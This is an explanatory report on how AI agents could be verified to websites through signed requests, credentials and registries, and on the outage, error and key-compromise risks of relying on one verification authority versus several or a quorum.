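# Relying on a single authority to verify AI agents: the risks of outage, error and key compromise

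## What an agent verification authority does and how it can fail

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as comparing prices or booking a hotel. An agent verification authority is a body that tells websites, online services and other agents (the relying sites) which agents are genuine. It can later withdraw its verification of an agent.

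The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists yet, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The closest precedent it names is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer of website certificates that became near-universal. Under one similar proposal, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a bank could check an agent's credential against a public registry with the state or a designated authority at its root. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys, and that the commercial products for agent identity use incompatible formats and sources of trust.

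### Keys, signatures and credentials

Suppose a traveller asks an agent, operated by a fictional company called Larkspur, to find a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros. The agent visits an airline's website, and the airline wants to know whose agent it is. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If the agent overspends, somebody has to work out who was involved and what authority each party had. The airline also wants to tell honest requests from malicious ones and to manage the load on its servers.

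Simple methods of identifying an agent work badly. Any program can send the name "Larkspur" in its request. A network address reveals little when Larkspur rents its machines from a cloud provider that serves thousands of other customers. Larkspur could agree on a password with each airline, but it would need to do the same with every other site its agent might visit.

A better method is to use cryptography. Larkspur generates a matched pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software computes a digital signature from the private key and the text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. The check fails if someone alters the text. As long as the algorithm is sound, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

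The airline now knows that the holder of a certain key signed the request, but it has no reason to think that the key is Larkspur's. A credential can provide that reason, because it is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, an operator or a permission. The most common kind is the certificate, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). Larkspur's certificate might read, in effect, "this key is that of Larkspur's booking agent, until 31 March". *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) points out that certificates can be sent over untrusted connections and kept in unsecured storage, because the recipient can check the signature and the dates independently.

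To check the authority's signature, though, the airline needs the authority's public key, which it must also get from somewhere. A second authority could certify that key, and a third could certify the second's, but the chain has to end at a trust anchor, a key that the airline accepts without further proof. Under one definition in the *trust anchor* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, the airline trusts such a key because somebody built it into the software or installed it by a separate secure route, not because another party vouches for it. The airline's own checks will therefore not reveal a bad anchor.

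A certificate is valid until it expires or is revoked. It expires automatically on the end date in its signed text. The authority can revoke it earlier, for instance because a thief has copied Larkspur's private key. In the traditional method that Cooper describes, the authority regularly publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers, perhaps hourly, daily or weekly, and sites download it. If the list is weekly, a site can take up to a week to learn of a theft. An online service that reports the status of individual certificates is faster, but the site must also trust that service, whereas it need not trust the server that distributes a signed list.

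### One request, from signing to admission

The signing steps below follow *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard from the Web Bot Auth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft does not include an agent authority or revocation, so the steps involving them follow the certificate model.

1. Larkspur's software writes a request for the airline's fare page and signs it. The signature covers the airline's host name, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, because an eavesdropper who copies a signature that covers only the host name can reuse it at the same airline until it lapses. This step happens entirely at Larkspur.

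2. The airline's server looks for Larkspur's public key and credential. On a first visit it has to fetch them from a web address that the request supplies, so it depends on Larkspur's server at that moment. On later visits it uses a stored copy until the copy grows stale.

3. The server checks the request's signature against the public key and compares the two times with its own clock. This is local.

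4. The server checks the credential's signature with the authority's public key, which it already holds as a trust anchor, and reads the expiry date. This is local too.

5. The server checks whether the authority has revoked the credential. With a recent revocation list in storage the check is local. With an online query, or a list that has run out, the airline depends on the authority at that moment.

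6. The airline decides whether to admit the agent, under its own rules. A valid signature, as Meunier and Major stress, does not establish that the agent is benign or that anybody authorised the request. Otsuka and colleagues make a related point about language models in particular: the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

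The airline therefore needs someone else's server only at steps 2 and 5, and stored copies usually remove even that need. Step 4 works without contacting the authority, but it is reliable only if the authority issued the credential carefully and has kept its signing key secure since then. The airline can notice an outage because a server fails to answer at step 2 or 5, whereas a thief with the authority's key passes step 4 and the visit looks normal in the airline's logs.

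### Four failures

No widely trusted authority for agents is in operation, so evidence about how one might fail has to come by analogy from other services. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued at least 531 rogue certificates, one of which was used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, according to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012). In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike disabled some 8.5 million Windows machines with an update that had 21 input fields where its software expected 20, as CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) together record. In November 2025 a faulty bot-detection file spread through the whole network of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), some customers' sites returned errors,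 while others gave all traffic a bot score of zero and blocked legitimate visitors if the site had rules against bots.

Four failures matter most for an authority that vouches for agents. Much depends on whether a site refuses a request (fails closed) or admits it (fails open) when it cannot complete a check.

| Failure | Blocks legitimate agents? | Admits impostors? | Sites reached |
|---|---|---|---|
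| Faulty update | Yes, if sites cannot read it or it contains wrong entries | Sometimes, if it omits revocations or sites fail open | Every site that loads it |
| Outage | Yes, where sites fail closed | Yes, where sites fail open and the impostor holds a revoked credential | Every site that needs a fresh answer during the outage |
| Compromised signing key | Yes, through forged revocations | Yes, through forged credentials | Every site that accepts the key, within whatever limits it sets on the key's use |
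| Mistaken revocation | Yes | No | Every site that receives and acts on the wrong status |

Even a small mistake in an update can cause verification to fail. If the authority sends out a new list of approved agents with one malformed line, the airline's software may crash on that line, or it may skip the rest of the file and reject Larkspur's agent as unknown. A faulty update can also make the software accept keys it should reject. If the new file omits some old revocations, a key that Larkspur reported stolen last month will work again. This error is harder to notice because it gives honest customers no reason to complain.

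Heavy traffic can cause an outage even when no equipment breaks. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for decentralised agent identity, warns that central authentication can become a bottleneck when very large numbers of agents arrive at the same time. How far an outage spreads depends a good deal on how sites treat their stored copies of operators' keys. Meunier and Major explain that when a site reaches an operator's key directory and finds a key missing, that is evidence that the operator has removed it. When the site cannot reach the directory at all, it has no new evidence about the key and must keep its stored copy. Software can easily confuse the two cases, which would turn an operator's outage into a revocation of all that operator's keys, at every site at once. Their rule concerns a single operator's directory, but with a shared authority the same mistake would shut out the agents of every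 operator the authority vouches for.

A compromised key is the worst of the four because an attacker can use it to do both kinds of damage deliberately. A thief who copies Larkspur's private key can pose as Larkspur, but one who copies the authority's signing key can pose as anyone. Cooper adds that the thief can issue bogus revocation lists, which would let the thief expel honest agents while admitting false ones. Recovery is also disruptive once the authority discovers the theft, because sites can no longer tell which of its past credentials are real. Losing the key without theft, say in a fire with no backup, is less serious. Nobody can forge anything, but the authority can no longer publish revocations or switch to a new key in an orderly way.

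A system's design can limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an architecture in which each organisation runs its own certificate authority and there is no common root. A thief who takes over one organisation's authority cannot use it to issue credentials in another's name. However, the design does not detect the theft, and its evaluation did not measure how long recovery takes.

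A mistaken revocation can happen without an attack or a crash. Around 7 October 2016, the certificate authority GlobalSign withdrew a cross-certificate, which used one of its root keys to certify another. From 13 October, its online status service gave inaccurate answers about several intermediate certificates (the links between a root key and the certificates of individual websites), and some browsers treated them as revoked. The content-delivery company Fastly noted that the problem could last up to four days for a given user, because the user's machine had stored the wrong answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Certificate Snafu Forces Global Sites Offline* described chaos and said some of the world's most popular websites were inaccessible, while Fastly saw no notable fall in traffic across its customers. Both accounts may be right, since only some browsers made this error. This matters for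 an agent authority because the stored answers that keep sites working during an outage also prolong an error after the authority has corrected it.

### Why a shared fault differs from many separate ones

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that such failures make redundancy less effective.

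If 1,000 travel sites each have their own way of checking agents, and each check breaks down independently on one day in 100, an average of ten sites turn Larkspur's agent away each day, and the number rarely passes 20. If all 1,000 sites instead rely on one authority that also breaks down on one day in 100, the long-run average is still ten sites a day, but every site turns the agent away on the same day.

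When two airlines share an authority, the traveller can't fall back on one if the other's check fails. If both fly to Lisbon and each airline's check fails on one day in 100, both refuse the agent on one day in 100 when they share the authority, compared with one day in 10,000 when their checks fail independently.

A specialised authority would probably be more reliable than a small airline's own check. Suppose each airline's check fails on one day in 100 and the authority fails on one day in 1,000. With the authority, a traveller who can use only one airline is blocked a tenth as often. But a traveller who can choose between two is blocked ten times as often, because an authority failure blocks both airlines at once, while two independent checks would both fail on only one day in 10,000. The authority can therefore reduce failures on average and still make simultaneous failures more common.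 This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of separate checks, because real sites often share software or a cloud provider and their failures are never fully independent.

The same reach is the main attraction of an authority. If Larkspur's agent begins to do harm, the authority can shut it out of all 1,000 sites with one decision, which takes effect as the sites refresh their records. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with them all.

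## Finding the trust anchors in current agent verification schemes

Every scheme for identifying agents has a trust anchor. You can find it by working backwards from one decision, such as an airline admitting Larkspur's agent. The questions at each step are who holds the key or list that settled the matter, whether the airline had to fetch anything while the agent waited, how long the airline can rely on a stored copy, and what would stop working if the holder disappeared.

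Web Bot Auth, the signing method in the draft by Meunier and Major, is a good place to start because companies already use it. Vercel, Shopify and Visa had implemented it by October 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Researchers have proposed more ambitious designs, but those exist mainly as papers and prototypes.

### Web Bot Auth, from the signature to the domain name

Larkspur's software adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a web request. `Signature` holds the signature itself, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature-Agent` gives the web address where Larkspur publishes its keys. In the August 2026 draft by Meunier and Major, the signature covers these items:

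- The airline's host name, or the full address of the page. The draft advises agents to cover the type of request and the page as well, so that nobody can copy a signature from a fare search and reuse it to submit a booking.
- `created` and `expires`, the time of signing and the time after which the airline should reject the signature. A gap of one minute is often enough, according to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators.
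- `keyid`, a fingerprint computed from the public key, which tells the airline which of Larkspur's keys to use.
- `tag`, a fixed label showing that the signature belongs to this scheme.
- The `Signature-Agent` address, if the agent sends one. Nobody can then swap in a different address without breaking the signature.

The airline's server uses that address to fetch Larkspur's key directory, a file that by default sits at a fixed "well-known" path on Larkspur's domain. It then checks the signature with the key that matches `keyid`. The sample directory in the draft has a cache lifetime of 86,400 seconds, or one day.

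In this scheme, sites identify Larkspur by its address, so its keys can change. Larkspur publishes a new key beside the old one, waits, and then removes the old one, and sites recognise it throughout. If an agent sends no address, sites can identify it only by its key, so they won't recognise it after the key changes.

Sites have to store the address and the key as a pair. Suppose an impostor publishes a key in its own directory, and the airline stores that key under its fingerprint alone. The impostor could then sign a request that names Larkspur's address, and the airline would find a matching key and blame Larkspur for whatever the impostor did. Larkspur could not detect or stop this, as Meunier and Major point out, because the airline would never fetch Larkspur's directory.

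If the directory goes offline, a site with no stored copy cannot verify Larkspur. Meunier and Major expect an outage to affect every site whose copy expires during it, so it is safest to assume that a stored copy will keep verification working for up to a day at the sample setting.

The airline still needs a reason to believe that the directory is Larkspur's. It fetches the directory over TLS, the encryption that protects web pages, and Larkspur's server presents an ordinary website certificate. "Authority over the domain comes from the TLS connection to the directory," Meunier and Major write. The trust anchors are therefore the certificate authorities that the airline's software already accepts. The airline also depends on the domain name system (DNS) to tell its server which machine answers for Larkspur's domain.

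An attacker who took over Larkspur's DNS records could direct the fetch to another machine. They could probably also get a genuine certificate for the domain, since certificate authorities commonly check control of a domain through those same records. An attacker who could intercept the fetch could instead use a rogue certificate like the ones from DigiNotar. The draft recommends that each key in a directory sign the directory's response, which stops people from passing off a copy of someone else's directory as their own, but a hijacker could still list new keys and sign with those.

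### Lists of approved agents

Many sites let the company whose network carries their traffic decide which agents to admit. To join Cloudflare's list of verified bots, an agent's operator submits the address of its key directory through a form and waits for approval before sending signed requests. Cloudflare's list is therefore a further trust anchor for every site that relies on the "verified" label. A site that prefers to check signatures itself can ask Cloudflare to turn off Cloudflare's check.

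Sites that rely on a shared checker also depend on which version of the protocol it supports. The newest draft, from August 2026, requires signers to use the labelled form of the `Signature-Agent` header, but Cloudflare follows earlier drafts and rejects that form. If Cloudflare's guide is up to date, an agent built to the newest draft would fail verification at every site that leaves the check to Cloudflare. The newest draft allows but does not require sites to accept the old form as well.

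A site doesn't have to depend on one company's list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a registry as a plain text file of web addresses. Each address leads to a card with an agent's name, contact details and keys, or to the keys alone. Anyone can host a registry on GitHub or a public file server, and a site can import several. Sites download the file in advance and check for changes now and then. The registry's operator can also send them a signed notice when it adds or removes an entry, though sites should confirm a removal by downloading the file again.

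If a registry's host disappears, sites still have their last copy but miss later changes. The registry file normally lists addresses for fetching keys, not the keys themselves, so sites still depend on certificates and DNS to fetch them.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepted that signing each request was the right method but argued that the design made Cloudflare both the judge of which agents to trust and the way into the scheme. Operators had to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum traffic volume, and they dropped off the list if their traffic died down. That puts new and niche agents at a disadvantage. The registry format is relevant to this complaint because Nemethi asked for a neutral directory not tied to any single verifier.

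The nearest thing to a reply came two months later, when Meunier and Guerreiro of Cloudflare announced the registry format. PPC Land reported that the aim was an open system in which many people curate lists and small sites are not locked into one vendor. Cloudflare also publishes its own list in the format, so that sites on other networks can use it. The format resolves the technical half of the complaint, since a site can now choose its list. But Cloudflare's list comes built into a service that many sites already buy, and a neutral list helps a new agent only at the sites that import it. How far Cloudflare remains the arbiter therefore depends on which lists sites adopt.

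Trust can also be concentrated on the agents' side. In the public preview of Web Bot Auth on its Bedrock AgentCore platform, Amazon signed with one service key for all customers and planned to give each customer a separate key later. While customers share a key, a site cannot use the signature to block one without blocking the rest, and anyone who stole the key could impersonate the whole platform. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with intermediaries that act for millions of people and hide the individual user from the site. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports one remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent.

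Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, two payment schemes developed with Cloudflare, also build on Web Bot Auth. A merchant using either scheme would be trusting both the signatures and whoever decides which shopping agents it should accept, and the use of Web Bot Auth does not show who makes that decision.

### Every party behind one admitted request

Suppose the airline uses Cloudflare to check signatures and admits agents on Cloudflare's list. Larkspur's agent asks for the Lisbon fares. The table lists everyone that request depends on.

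| Party | Must it be working when the request arrives? | What could it do if dishonest or compromised? |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur, which holds the signing key | Yes | Let somebody else sign as Larkspur |
| The host of Larkspur's key directory | Only if Cloudflare lacks a current copy | Publish an attacker's key under Larkspur's address |
| The DNS operators for Larkspur's domain, up to the DNS root | Only if Cloudflare has to fetch the directory | Send the fetch to an attacker's machine |
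| The certificate authority that Larkspur uses | No, unless Larkspur's certificate is about to expire | Certify an attacker's machine as Larkspur's |
| Every other certificate authority that Cloudflare's software accepts | No | Certify an attacker's machine as Larkspur's, without Larkspur ever having dealt with it |
| Whoever maintains the list of accepted certificate authorities | No | Add a bad authority, or remove the one Larkspur uses |
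| The source of Cloudflare's clock time | Not at that moment, if the clock is still roughly right | Make old signatures look current, or current ones look old |
| Cloudflare, as keeper of the approved list | Not if its servers hold a copy | Approve an impostor, or drop Larkspur |
| Cloudflare, as the network that checks and forwards the request | Yes | Admit or refuse anyone |
| The airline | Yes | Refuse the agent for reasons of its own |

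With current copies stored, only Larkspur, Cloudflare and the airline have to be working, but everyone in the table has to be honest, or at least to have been honest when Cloudflare last relied on them. Stored copies therefore protect the request much better against outages than against compromise.

Cached copies can make a compromise last longer. Suppose a hijacker controls Larkspur's domain for ten minutes, and a site refreshes its copy of the directory during those ten minutes. The site stores the hijacker's key and may keep accepting it after Larkspur recovers the domain. The cache lifetime comes with the file, so the hijacker chooses that too, and the one-day figure offers no protection unless the site sets its own limit.

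If the airline checked signatures itself and ignored Cloudflare's list, it would no longer rely on Cloudflare's judgement, but it would still depend on the DNS operators and all the certificate authorities in its own software.

### The standards work in late 2026

The Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) received its charter on 23 October 2025. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational guidance in August 2026. By September its page listed no documents for any of these milestones.

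The draft by Meunier and Major remains an individual proposal and will lapse on 7 February 2027 unless they renew it. TinyFish, which comments on web agents, noted that the working group had not adopted the June 2026 version. The registry draft is due to lapse on 12 December 2026.

A finished standard would still not create a verification authority. The charter excludes assigning reputations to particular bots and authenticating the person behind an agent. It also excludes interfaces meant for software, so the standard would cover Larkspur's agent reading the airline's web pages but not calling its booking interface directly. The group promises to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", which commits it to considering the burden on bots and sites but does not rule out any particular design.

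Its members were also still discussing what the standard is for. In April, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) set out possible uses to help the group discuss its scope. In July, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposed a way for sites to admit wanted traffic and limit its rate without tying a request to a specific sender. That would suit an airline worried about server load, but not one that needs to know whom to hold liable for a booking.

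The discussion spread further in November. Flanagan reported that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, where it came up in two other working groups and in a session on tracing delegation to agents. Rijo reported that a new coalition, whose members had not been named, was taking agent identity to the IETF.

### Roots, registries and ledgers

Four research designs use something other than a list of web addresses as their trust anchor. The last column of the table is an inference from each design. The published tests of Agent Root and AgentDID measured things like speed and cost, but not what happens when a party disappears.

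| Scheme and status | Holder of the top key or list | Lifetime of stored copies | If the holder disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Root, prototype | The root, which keeps a catalogue of authorised registries | Search services refresh the catalogue periodically | They keep the last catalogue but hear of no new or expelled registries |
| InterSAGE, proposal | A registry that signs every agent's card | Until the card expires | Existing cards still verify, but there are no new cards or revocations |
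| NANDA index, proposal with prototype parts | The index for address records, and separate issuers for agents' details | One hour for the sample address record | Sites lose the route to an agent as records expire |
| AgentDID, tested on a public test network | The issuers on each site's own list | Until the credential expires | The issuer's existing credentials lapse one by one |

**Agent Root.** *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) places one root above many registries. The root authorises each registry to use a fixed domain suffix and does not deal with individual agents. Larkspur's agent would be named with Larkspur's own domain followed by its registry's suffix.

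Search services copy the root's catalogue, then collect records from the registries it lists. An attacker who controlled the root could authorise a false registry, but its agents would carry that registry's suffix, so a site that checked the suffix could tell them from Larkspur's real agent.

The root works alongside the older anchors. At the basic level of checking, a site relies on both a public certificate authority and a private one. Higher levels add a public log of registrations and signed DNS records. The prototype found agents in 25 milliseconds on average and handled more than 29,000 lookups a second. The system shares the name ATI with a different architecture that has no common root.

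**InterSAGE.** In the design that Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose, a Global Agent Registry signs a card for each agent:

card = Sign_registry(identifier ‖ public key ‖ maximum permissions)

The symbol ‖ means the items are joined end to end. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's signature, a fingerprint of the agent's code and the operator's login. It also keeps the revocation record, and revoking one agent's card revokes the cards of all agents that agent delegated work to.

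This gives the registry's root key more power than the root has in Agent Root. A thief could sign a card in Larkspur's own name, with no unfamiliar suffix to reveal the forgery. Zou and colleagues treat theft of the root key as outside the protocol and leave it to measures such as specialised key-storage hardware. They allow a federation of registries or a shared ledger to replace the single central service, but they do not work out how either would limit the damage from a theft.

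*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes the NANDA index, which signs a record, at most 120 bytes long, of where to find an agent's details. Separate issuers sign the details themselves. Sites choose which issuers to trust, so they need not all rely on one authority.

The design uses credentials that last less than five minutes, so that revocation takes effect quickly. An issuer therefore has to keep renewing them, and if it were down for more than five minutes, its agents would have no valid credentials. Despite the paper's title, a site normally needs DNS to reach an agent's details, because they are kept at a web address on the agent's own domain.

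**AgentDID** stores the agent's public keys on a ledger, a shared record that no single party controls. The site reads the key from the ledger and asks the agent to sign a random number, which shows that the agent currently holds the private key. It then checks the agent's credentials against its own list of trusted issuers. The ledger replaces Larkspur's key directory, but the site still relies on the issuers as authorities. The security proof in *AgentDID* assumes that issuers do their work correctly, so it doesn't cover a compromised issuer.

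### Company directories and other registries

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares several registries whose anchors are easier to identify. One is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a managed directory in which a company controls its agents' access and life cycle. Its anchor is the directory service Microsoft runs, together with the rules each customer sets.

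The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to agents. Publishers log in through GitHub, and those who want a name based on a domain add a DNS record to prove they control it. Applications keep their own copies of the list, so their users do not contact the registry directly. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent can describe itself in a file on its own domain, and web certificates identify the server. The AGNTCY directory spreads its records over many machines but signs them through Sigstore, a signing service. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Sigstore's root of trust is partly centralised.

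The trust anchor is harder to identify in the Agent Name Service. Zou and colleagues describe the service as a directory modelled on DNS and built on public-key certificates. That implies an issuing authority at the top, but doesn't indicate which organisation would run it.

### Shared dependencies beneath separate schemes

These schemes have different operators, but many of them depend on domain names. Web Bot Auth, A2A and the usual form of NANDA use files on an agent's own domain. The MCP Registry and Agent Root use DNS records to check who controls a domain. Even in AgentDID, an issuer may identify an agent's controller through a website with verified domain ownership.

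However, the same event can harm these schemes in different ways. If Larkspur's DNS service fails, a site without stored copies cannot fetch Larkspur's Web Bot Auth keys or NANDA details. If an attacker takes over the domain, Web Bot Auth accepts the attacker's keys as Larkspur's. NANDA is safer because the attacker can withhold Larkspur's details but cannot forge an issuer's signature on new ones. With Agent Root, the attacker might pass a registry's domain test and enrol a false agent in Larkspur's name. Accepting either Web Bot Auth or NANDA therefore protects an airline against a hijacked domain no better than using Web Bot Auth alone, but requiring both gives it some protection.

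Several schemes can also depend on GitHub. It handles logins for the MCP Registry, can host Web Bot Auth registries, and is one of the services an InterSAGE operator might use to log in. If two registries with different curators both kept their files on GitHub, an outage there could make both unreachable, although sites would still have their last copies.

The schemes also share a signature algorithm, Ed25519. Cloudflare's version of Web Bot Auth, InterSAGE and the NANDA index all use it, and so do the sample identifiers in AgentDID. A serious flaw in Ed25519 would let attackers forge signatures in all four, regardless of who held the keys. The Web Bot Auth draft permits other algorithms, but Cloudflare's guide provides only for Ed25519, so an agent's operator could not protect itself at sites that use Cloudflare by switching to another.

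## Choosing between one authority, several authorities and a quorum

Whether it helps to have several authorities instead of one depends on how many must vouch for Larkspur's agent before the airline admits it. The airline could require any one authority, all of them, or a quorum of at least k of the n authorities. With a quorum, either Larkspur would collect credentials from k authorities, or the authorities would produce one joint signature by threshold signing, which works only when at least k key holders take part.

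### The arithmetic for independent authorities

Let p be the chance that someone steals an authority's signing key in a given year, and q the share of time that an authority is unavailable. Assume all n authorities have the same p and q, that they fail independently, and that the airline rejects an agent when it can't get enough answers.

If any one authority suffices, a thief is unsuccessful only when all n keep their keys safe, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. An outage blocks Larkspur only when all n are down together. So:

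compromise = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

outage = qⁿ

If all n must agree, the two formulas change places. The thief needs every key, and one authority's outage is enough to block Larkspur:

compromise = pⁿ

outage = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a quorum, the thief needs k keys. Larkspur's agent is blocked once n − k + 1 authorities are down, because fewer than k are left. The chance that exactly i authorities lose their keys is C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i authorities from n. Adding up the cases gives:

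compromise = the sum of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n

outage = the sum of C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from n − k + 1 to n

Setting k to 1 or n gives the earlier formulas. Engineers use the same calculations for machinery, and NIST's statistics handbook calls the general case the "r out of n model".

Now take p = 1% and q = 0.1%. These are round numbers for illustration, since nobody has measured either for an agent authority.

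| Rule | Compromise in a year | Outage, as a share of time | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1% | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 1.6 minutes |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 0.3 seconds |
| All five | 0.00000001% | 0.5% | 44 hours |

For a three-of-five quorum, there are ten ways to choose the three authorities whose keys are stolen, so the main term is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.001%. The cases with four or five stolen keys add almost nothing. Replacing 0.01 with q in the same calculation gives an outage probability of about one in a hundred million.

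Accepting any one of five authorities practically eliminates outages, but it makes a compromise almost five times as likely as with a single authority, because a thief only has to break into the weakest of the five. Website certificates work this way, since a browser normally accepts a certificate from any authority on its list. If each authority had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a list of 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one compromise. Requiring all five authorities to agree leaves almost no risk of forgery but causes 44 hours of outages. Requiring any three of the five brings both outages and the risk of forgery far below those of a single authority.

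The rule for admitting agents also determines who can shut one out. If approval from any one of the five authorities is enough, all five must withdraw theirs before Larkspur's agent stops working, so the first authority to notice that it is doing harm can't stop it alone. If all five must approve, any one of them can shut the agent out, and so can anyone who steals one of their keys. If three of the five must approve, shutting the agent out takes three withdrawals, which protects Larkspur against a single mistaken revocation but makes a harmful agent slower to stop.

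The compromise figures also assume that a thief who takes three keys in the same year can use them together. The real risk is lower if authorities usually discover a theft within weeks and replace the key, and higher if thefts go unnoticed for several years, because the thief then has longer to collect the other keys.

### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

*Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a short note by Adams at NASA, gives the example of a military planner who sends eight helicopters on a rescue that needs six. If each helicopter has an 80% chance of lasting the mission, the rescue has a 79.7% chance of success. This calculation does not consider common-cause failure, as Adams points out, and one storm could ground all eight helicopters.

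Separate organisations can still have this problem even if they build their systems separately. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, a software technique in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the vote should be much more reliable than any one program.

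*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

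Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

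Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Californian programs failed on all 323. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one input.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

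The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

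Two experiments in 2026 found the same pattern in programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million test inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many versions had the same geometrical mistake: they used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

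Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. The reduction would have been far larger if the versions had failed independently. The 115 coincidences expected under independence, divided among the 1,128 possible pairs of versions, come to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would then have failed about 0.3 times on average.

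*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A vote among five versions achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all five. Authorities that use the same AI model to write their software may therefore share more faults than their separate ownership suggests.

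These experiments concern programming errors, so they are most relevant to faulty updates and security holes in the authorities' software. They provide no evidence about bribed employees or stolen hardware, and those failures could be closer to independent across authorities.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, it splits the failure rate λ of each component into two parts:

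λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone, and the second covers events that make every component in the group fail together. β is therefore the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

The same split works for the yearly chance of compromise, p. The chance that a thief defeats the quorum is close to βp plus the quorum formula with (1 − β)p in place of p.

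Suppose that 10% of compromises have a common cause. For a quorum of three out of five authorities, the common part of the risk is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, and the independent part is 0.0007%. The total is about 0.1%, roughly a hundred times the 0.001% in the table. The quorum is still ten times as safe as a single authority, compared with a thousand times if all compromises were independent.

The effect on outages is even larger. If 10% of outages also have a common cause, the quorum is down for about 53 minutes a year (0.01% of the time) instead of a third of a second.

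No choice of k and n can reduce the risk below βp. Rausand and Lundteigen illustrate this with two safety systems, one that needs one of its two channels to work and one that needs two of its three. The common-cause term is the same for both, although the independent terms differ. Moving from two of three authorities to three of five cuts the risk of compromise thirtyfold if failures are independent, but only from 0.12% to 0.10% if β is 10%. Halving β would reduce the risk much more than adding the two authorities, bringing the three-of-five figure down to 0.05%.

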